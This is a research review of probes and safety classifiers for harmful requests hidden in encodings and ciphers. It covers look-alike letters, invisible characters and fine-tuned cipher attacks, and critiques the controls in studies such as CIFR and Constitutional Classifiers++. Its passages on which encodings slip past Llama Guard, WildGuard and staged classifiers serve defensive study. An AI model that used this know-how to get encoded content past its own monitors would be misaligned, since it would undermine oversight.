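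The probe results that seem to agree come from a probe trained on every request and a threshold that half the harmless requests exceed. Under those conditions, for the encodings that passed, at most 4 requests per 100 were blocked without also being classified as harmful. With held-out requests and the stricter threshold, that rose to between 7 and 26 per 100. The probe could have missed the harm in many of these requests.

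Verdicts on the same text can also differ widely: Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful requests in wide letters, and WildGuard blocked none. Neither probe result for wide letters passed the controls, so the study does not show whether WildGuard failed to decode the requests or decoded them and let them through.

### The effect of the wrapper

Zhang and colleagues also tested the wrapper alone, by putting plaintext requests inside it.

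*Unread or Unenforced?* checked the classifiers' verdicts against harmless plaintext requests in the wrapper. An encoding passed only if the classifier blocked more of the encoded harmful requests than of these harmless ones. Stacked accents had passed all the controls on the probe but failed this check on WildGuard. WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests with accents, but it blocked 44 of the harmless plaintext requests in the wrapper and 45 without it. Its blocks on the accented requests are therefore not evidence that it recognised the harm in them.

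Otherwise, the wrapper had a fairly small effect on the classifiers, measured by the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless requests that each one blocked. Llama Guard's gap was 0.75 on plaintext, 0.67 on plaintext inside the wrapper for invisible characters, and 0.54 once the characters were inserted. The wrapper for look-alike letters alone lowered WildGuard's gap from 0.54 to 0.36, but, oddly, encoding the request as well brought it back to 0.52.

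The effect was sometimes much larger on chat models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues used look-alike letters to measure the same kind of gap for refusals.

| Model | Plaintext | Plaintext in the wrapper | Look-alike letters in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

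On Llama, adding a wrapper sentence that claimed the request was encoded, when it was not, raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The wrapper caused about four-fifths of Llama's total loss of ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the look-alike letters added little. Qwen was almost unaffected by the wrapper and lost this ability mainly when the letters changed. With the wrapper, Mistral refused many more harmful requests but only a few more harmless ones, which widened the gap between the two refusal rates.

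The wrapper test has its own weakness, because it falsely tells the model that a readable request is encoded, and some models may react to the contradiction. The refusal figures also need caution, because the judge was told to count replies that only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it as refusals. Two other language models checked a sample of these refusals and estimated the share of such replies at 49% and 63%. For look-alike letters, excluding replies that repeated the text hardly changed the gaps, so repetition does not explain the collapse on Llama.

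A difference in decoding ability doesn't explain the gaps either. Models could refuse harmless encoded requests more often because they decode them less well, so Zhang and colleagues measured decoding separately for harmful and harmless requests. For look-alike letters, the decoding rates differed by at most 0.02 on three models and by 0.10 on Tülu.

The wrapper also complicates a finding about safety training. Tülu's developers released copies of the model from three stages of training, and its gap on plaintext grew from 0.55 at the first stage to 0.80 at the last. The gap shrank by 0.35, 0.50 and 0.34 on look-alike letters, so training did not make the model more robust to the encoding. But the wrapper accounts for 0.28 of the 0.37 that the finished model lost in the experiment above. The loss that remained after training may have been mostly a reaction to being told that a request was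 encoded.

### Why the wrapper matters for probes

The refusal results for the four chat models also matter for probes. Researchers typically train a probe on plaintext requests without a wrapper, then test transfer on encoded requests inside one. If the probe partly tracks refusal, harmless requests in a wrapper could score high on Llama whatever their encoding. The AUROC would fall, and researchers would attribute the drop to the encoding. Setting a new threshold would not help, because the wrapper would have narrowed the difference between harmful and harmless scores as well as shifting both.

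A similar confusion appears in work on evaluation tests. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of chat messages as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark questions, and it labelled none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout of the questions rather than their style.

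Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, which lowered the error on the rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. The new probe identified all the conversational test items. But the new prompts used to evaluate it came from the same four datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. The experiment is better evidence that the first probe relied on format than that the second one detected tests in general.

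The same design would suit encoded requests. Researchers could train a probe on plaintext harmful and harmless requests, with half of each in the wrapper and half without it. The wrapper would then carry no information about the label, and the probe would still not be trained on encoded text. They could test the probe first on held-out plaintext in the wrapper, then on encoded text in the wrapper. A drop in performance at the first step would be due to the wrapper, and any further drop would be due to the encoding.

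### Mixed plain and encoded text

A wrapper also mixes ordinary text with encoded text, which affects any method that averages over tokens. Suppose the wrapper has ten tokens of five characters each and the encoded request has ten tokens averaging 1.5 characters. The whole prompt then averages 3.25 characters per token, above the cut-offs of 2.7 to 2.9 that Zychlinski and Kainan used to detect encoded text, so it would pass as ordinary. A five-token window within the encoded part would still average about 1.5. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their method works on stretches as short as about three tokens.

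A probe that averages activations over the whole prompt could lose the signal in the same way. If the harm is represented only in the encoded half, the average halves the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Reading activations only at the last token of the encoded part avoids this, but the researcher has to know where that part ends. That is easy in a laboratory test, because the researcher wrote the wrapper. For prompts from real users, a window like the one Zychlinski and Kainan used could find the encoded part.

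Some encodings mix plain and encoded text even without a wrapper. The look-alike substitution in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* replaces only 21 letters, counting capitals and small letters separately. It changes only the "e" and the "a" in "bread" and nothing in "truth", so a few words in each request may keep their original tokens. This makes look-alike letters a weaker test of decoding than a full cipher. The invisible characters leave no such words, because they separate every letter from the next.

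Neither study encoded only part of a request, such as its most alarming words. A natural next experiment would encode a growing share of the words in matched harmful and harmless requests and plot the probe's AUROC on held-out items. If the probe depended on a few words, its score should drop sharply when those words were encoded. Encoding an equal number of unimportant words in the same requests would show how much of the drop came from the encoding itself.

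### One set of requests and two small classifiers

Both studies used the same 200 requests for their final tests, and Zhang and colleagues also used them to choose layers, positions, thresholds and which encodings to report. Holding items out of the probe's training does not correct for those choices. The comparison with undecodable encodings corrects for some of them, since the same procedure produced both scores, but the remaining margins are small enough that a second set of requests could change which encodings pass.

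The models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters and cannot decode most of the ciphers. Repeating the test on a larger model would show whether base64 is still unmeasured when the model can read it. The controls would need some changes, because Zhang and colleagues require at least five undecodable encodings to set a floor, and a model that can decode nearly every encoding leaves few. Researchers would have to add rarer ciphers, or invent new ones and withhold the rule.

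The results are also correlational, so they do not show that the classifiers use what the probe detects. Zhang and colleagues propose erasing the probe's direction while the classifier reads an encoded request, then checking whether the verdict changes. The most useful cases would be harmful requests that Llama Guard currently blocks even when they contain invisible characters. If erasing the direction made Llama Guard let them through, and erasing random directions did not, then its verdicts on encoded text would depend on a direction learned only from plaintext.

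## Whether training on some encodings makes a probe work on others

The transfer tests so far used probes trained only on plaintext. A company building a detector would more likely train the probe on a few encodings and hope it worked on others. Youstra and colleagues tried this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), with a 70-billion-parameter model that they had taught to read the ciphers. Their probe caught 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three ciphers that were not in the probe's training data.

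### A benchmark of models that learned ciphers

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer could teach the model a cipher and then train it to answer harmful questions written in that cipher, and a filter that checks the training examples might not detect the harm. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFR to test defences against this. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for each cipher, first on harmless text and then on harmful questions and answers. They fine-tuned other copies on ordinary tasks, such as general chat and questions about proteins.

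Five of the seven ciphers replace letters, using ASCII code numbers, a Polybius square or one of three shuffled alphabets (WALNUT50, 51 and 52). The other two, STARTSPEAK and ENDSPEAK, hide each word of the message at the start or end of a line of innocent verse, so the text is in normal English words. The researchers dropped two harder ciphers because the model could not write harmful answers in them, so the copies in the benchmark could use their ciphers to some extent, unlike most of the small models in other probing studies.

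The probe reads the last token at layer 32 of 80. The researchers trained it on activations from many copies at once, including four of the cipher-trained ones. They compared it with a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024 and with the fine-tuned copies. They told both the Claude model and the copies to reject encrypted messages. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each flagged.

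| Cipher | In the probe's training data | Probe | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| WALNUT50 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| WALNUT51 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| STARTSPEAK | yes | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 |
| WALNUT52 | no | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| ENDSPEAK | no | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.885 |
| Polybius square | no | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

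OpenAI's moderation tool, which does not try to decode requests, flagged at most 0.2% of them in any cipher. The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the ordinary copies. Memorisation probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers kept the test requests out of the probe's training data, whatever the cipher.

### Harm or merely a cipher

Youstra and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of harm does not depend on the cipher. CIFR cannot establish this because it contains no harmless encoded requests. The researchers did not define what would count as harmless use of a cipher-trained copy of the model, so a rule that flagged all encoded text would score 1.000 on every cipher.

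The probe also has to catch harmful requests in plaintext, but a single weighted sum can detect both those and encoded text. Suppose the first number in an activation is high for harmful plaintext and the second is high for any encoded text. Plain harmless requests are at (0, 0), plain harmful ones at (4, 0), and all encoded ones at (0, 4), whatever their content. A probe that adds the two numbers and uses a threshold of 2 classifies everything in the benchmark correctly, but it would also flag harmless encoded text, such as a bread recipe.

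A classifier can do well on the letter ciphers just by detecting encryption. Claude Sonnet flagged every request in all five, probably because it had instructions to reject anything encrypted, but it did much worse on the poems, which look like ordinary text. The probe's 0.993 on ENDSPEAK, a poem cipher, is therefore more impressive than its other scores. But the probe had trained on STARTSPEAK, and both ciphers produce verse with very short lines, which is probably rare in the harmless data.

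The protein prompts are weak evidence that the probe does not flag every strange string. They probably include long strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and the probe almost never flagged them. The evidence is weak because the probe's training data included similar prompts as harmless examples.

According to the paper's description of the training procedure, the harmful examples come from cipher-trained copies of the model and the harmless ones from ordinary copies. A probe could therefore separate them without detecting the cipher, by using any lasting change that the harmful fine-tuning made to a copy's activations. The table shows how to distinguish these possibilities, assuming that each probe also detects harmful plaintext.

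| Request and copy of the model | In CIFR | Probe that detects harm | Probe that detects ciphers | Probe that detects cipher-trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, encoded, cipher-trained copy | yes | flags | flags | flags |
| Harmless, encoded, cipher-trained copy | no | passes | flags | flags |
| Harmless, plain, cipher-trained copy | no | passes | passes | flags |
| Harmless, plain, ordinary copy | yes | passes | passes | passes |

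One could test whether the probe recognises harm rather than just ciphers by giving the same copy harmful and harmless requests in the same unseen cipher and computing the AUROC. A score near 0.5 would mean that the probe detects only the cipher or the copy. This would take little extra work, because each copy learned its cipher from about 20,000 harmless examples, and one could set some of them aside. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would be better still.

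The gap matters less for the defence Youstra and colleagues had in mind. A customer who has secretly taught a model a cipher is suspicious whatever their next message contains, so a company might be content to flag every message they send in it.

### What the first cipher added

Youstra and colleagues also trained the probe on plaintext alone, then added one cipher at a time to the training data. They report that the plaintext probe had limited ability to detect harm in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding ASCII improved this ability sharply, while adding the two WALNUT ciphers and STARTSPEAK improved it less.

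The improvement can look larger than it is because the accuracy axis on the paper's graph runs only from 93% to 100%. The paper doesn't print the values, but the plaintext probe's test accuracy was apparently at least 93%, and adding ASCII and one WALNUT cipher to the training data raised it above 99%.

How poor 93% is depends on how many of the test prompts were encoded. If half were encoded and the probe made no mistakes on the others, it caught 86% of the encoded requests. If a tenth were encoded, it caught only 30%. The paper does not give the mix of prompts or break the result down by cipher, so both are possible.

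The jump after ASCII is consistent with either explanation of what the probe detects. If harm has a shared representation across encodings, examples in one cipher could teach the probe to rely less on features found only in plaintext. But if the probe detects ciphers, one cipher could be enough to teach it that encoded text counts as harmful. Youstra and colleagues write that the model "quickly adapts to the concept of ciphers", which would also describe a cipher detector.

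Testing the probe trained on plaintext and ASCII on ENDSPEAK alone would be more informative than adding more ciphers. ASCII requests are strings of numbers and ENDSPEAK requests are verse, so a high score could not come from a similar appearance. It could still come from the harmful fine-tuning that both copies of the model received.

### A hundred harm directions

Youstra and colleagues also claim that harm occupies many perpendicular directions, so a monitor that uses one of them could miss the rest. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this for 500 directions. The AUROC on test prompts was nearly unchanged for the first 100 directions and stayed above chance until about the 300th.

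The test results reflect a real difference between the classes, because directions fitted to random labels would not work on new prompts. The same result on the training prompts would mean little. With 8,192 numbers per activation and 1,000 examples, thousands of mutually perpendicular directions can each perfectly separate the classes, even when the labels are random.

But a single difference between harmful and harmless prompts can produce many successful probes. Suppose activations average (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (4, 2) on harmful ones. A difference-of-means probe has the direction (4, 2), and removing that direction makes the two averages equal, so the search ends after one step. Another fitting method might give (1, 0), which also separates the training examples well. Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 2), so the next probe has the direction (0, 1). These two probes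 are perpendicular and both work, even though the averages differ along only one direction.

With thousands of dimensions, this can continue for a long time. Removing a direction at an angle θ to the difference between the averages leaves a fraction sin θ of that difference. If every new probe were at 80 degrees to the remaining difference, 22% of the original would be left after 100 removals and 1% after 300. The 80 degrees is only illustrative, but it gives roughly the decline that the researchers observed. The number of directions therefore depends partly on the fitting method, not only on the model.

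The method also requires the classes to be very far apart, since a probe at such a wide angle uses only a small part of the difference between them. Such a large separation would be expected if the harmful prompts are encoded, the harmless ones are plain, and the two come from different copies. One could repeat the procedure on only harmless prompts, half of them encoded. If that also produced 100 directions, the count would not be evidence about harm.

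Youstra and colleagues used steering to test whether the directions affect the model's behaviour. The paper gives examples for five directions, using one harmful and one harmless request, both in plaintext. Strong steering often stopped the model from refusing the harmful request, but weaker steering generally did not. The researchers saw no meaningful change in the replies to the harmless request.

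These examples are weak evidence that the directions represent harm. Strong steering along the first direction stopped the refusal whichever way the researchers pushed. If the direction measured harm, pushing one way should have made the request seem less harmful and pushing the other way more harmful. Any large enough push may disrupt refusal, and two of the strongest also made the model repeat itself. The printed examples also lack a comparison with random directions of the same length, which Ball and colleagues used as a control.

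### Why a plaintext probe did better in another study

He and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their probe, trained only on plaintext, worked on learned ciphers. The choice of ciphers can't explain the difference, because both studies included ASCII, the Polybius square and WALNUT50. The table lists the other differences between the studies.

| | CIFR | Biological-weapons probe |
|---|---|---|
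| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Fine-tuning | harmless text in the cipher, then harmful answers | everyday conversations in the cipher |
| Layers | layer 32 of 80 | all 32 |
| Tokens | the last one | all of them, in windows of 16 |
| Harmful test examples | short requests from AdvBench | long conversations about biological weapons |
| Harmless test examples | plaintext, from other copies | probably everyday conversations, perhaps encoded |
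| Metric | accuracy at a threshold | AUROC |

Model size makes the conflict harder to explain, because the plaintext probe did better on the smaller model even though that model was worse at answering questions in WALNUT52. Youstra and colleagues gave models multiple-choice science questions in the encoding. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 24% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter one answered 61%. In plaintext they scored 83% and 95%.

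Recognising what a text is about may take much less skill than answering questions in cipher. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to ten models on 28 ciphers and found that models could translate encoded text into English accurately, but could become much less accurate on maths problems when they had to reason in the cipher. The small Llama may have recovered enough words to reveal a conversation's topic without being able to reason with them. He and colleagues also trained it on more cipher examples and with a larger adapter, so their copy may have learned the ciphers better.

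The metric is probably the most important difference, because a shift in the scores would lower accuracy in CIFR but leave an AUROC unchanged. Each cipher in CIFR has its own fine-tuned copy of the model, so either the new weights or the encoding could cause such a shift. Even for the probe trained on ciphers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered detection on the worst cipher from 98.7% to 91.3%, and the drop could be far larger for a probe trained on plaintext.

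CIFR has no harmless encoded requests, so any mistakes the plaintext probe made on ciphers must have been missed harmful requests. A downward shift in the scores would cause such misses, but so would a weaker signal. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the harmful and harmless examples differed in topic, which may have made the task too easy.

The choice of layer and token could also contribute, because the CIFR probe reads only one token at one layer. Youstra and colleagues found that most middle layers worked about equally well, but that result apparently comes from probes trained on ciphers, so a probe trained on plaintext may need a different layer.

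The loss of refusal is another possible cause. The second stage of fine-tuning in CIFR taught the copies to answer harmful encoded requests, whereas the adapters that He and colleagues used had no such stage. If a plaintext probe partly tracks refusal, this training would weaken its signal even if the copy still represented the harm. One could test this by applying the probe to each CIFR copy after it had learned the cipher and again after the harmful training. If detection dropped only after the harmful training, a failure to decode the requests could not explain the drop.

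The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the plaintext probe in CIFR had an overall accuracy of at least about 93%. Publishing the probe's AUROC for each cipher, measured against harmless requests in the same cipher, would show how much disagreement remains.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have started to use probes on public models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions work at Google to add them to production versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with separate classifiers that read a model's output together with the preceding conversation. This is meant to stop obfuscation attacks, in which a reply might look harmless out of context. The paper lists training models to resist obfuscation as future work.

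The Anthropic system also works in stages, and only content that an earlier stage has flagged goes to a stronger classifier that uses more computation. An encoded request that the first stage misses would therefore never reach the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so that stage can be imprecise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a first tier that decides only whether the content is related to biology. A probe that recovered the topic of a decoded request would be good enough for that, even if it could not judge the user's intent.

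In their cipher experiment, He and colleagues trained their own version of the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* on Llama-3.1-8B. This probe averages token scores over short windows and, in training, gives more weight to the windows with the highest averages. Like the probe they designed themselves, it worked well only once the model had learned the ciphers, and it then scored slightly lower than theirs on all five.

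They didn't test the Gemini design on ciphers, but they did test it on other unfamiliar inputs. It uses the score of the most suspicious window, so one alarming passage can decide the result. They measured AUROC over only low false-alarm rates, where guessing would score about 2%. Their Llama version scored 93.4% when the harmless conversations were everyday ones, but 19.6% when those conversations were also about biology. Google's own probes have different training data and run on a different model, so they may do much better.

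The same weakness could appear on encoded text once a model can decode it, because decoding restores the alarming words in harmless requests too. People send base64 for ordinary reasons, such as attaching an image or sharing a configuration file, so a deployed probe has to pass harmless encoded text as well as flag harmful text. Testing it only on encoded attacks would not show how often it wrongly flags harmless text.
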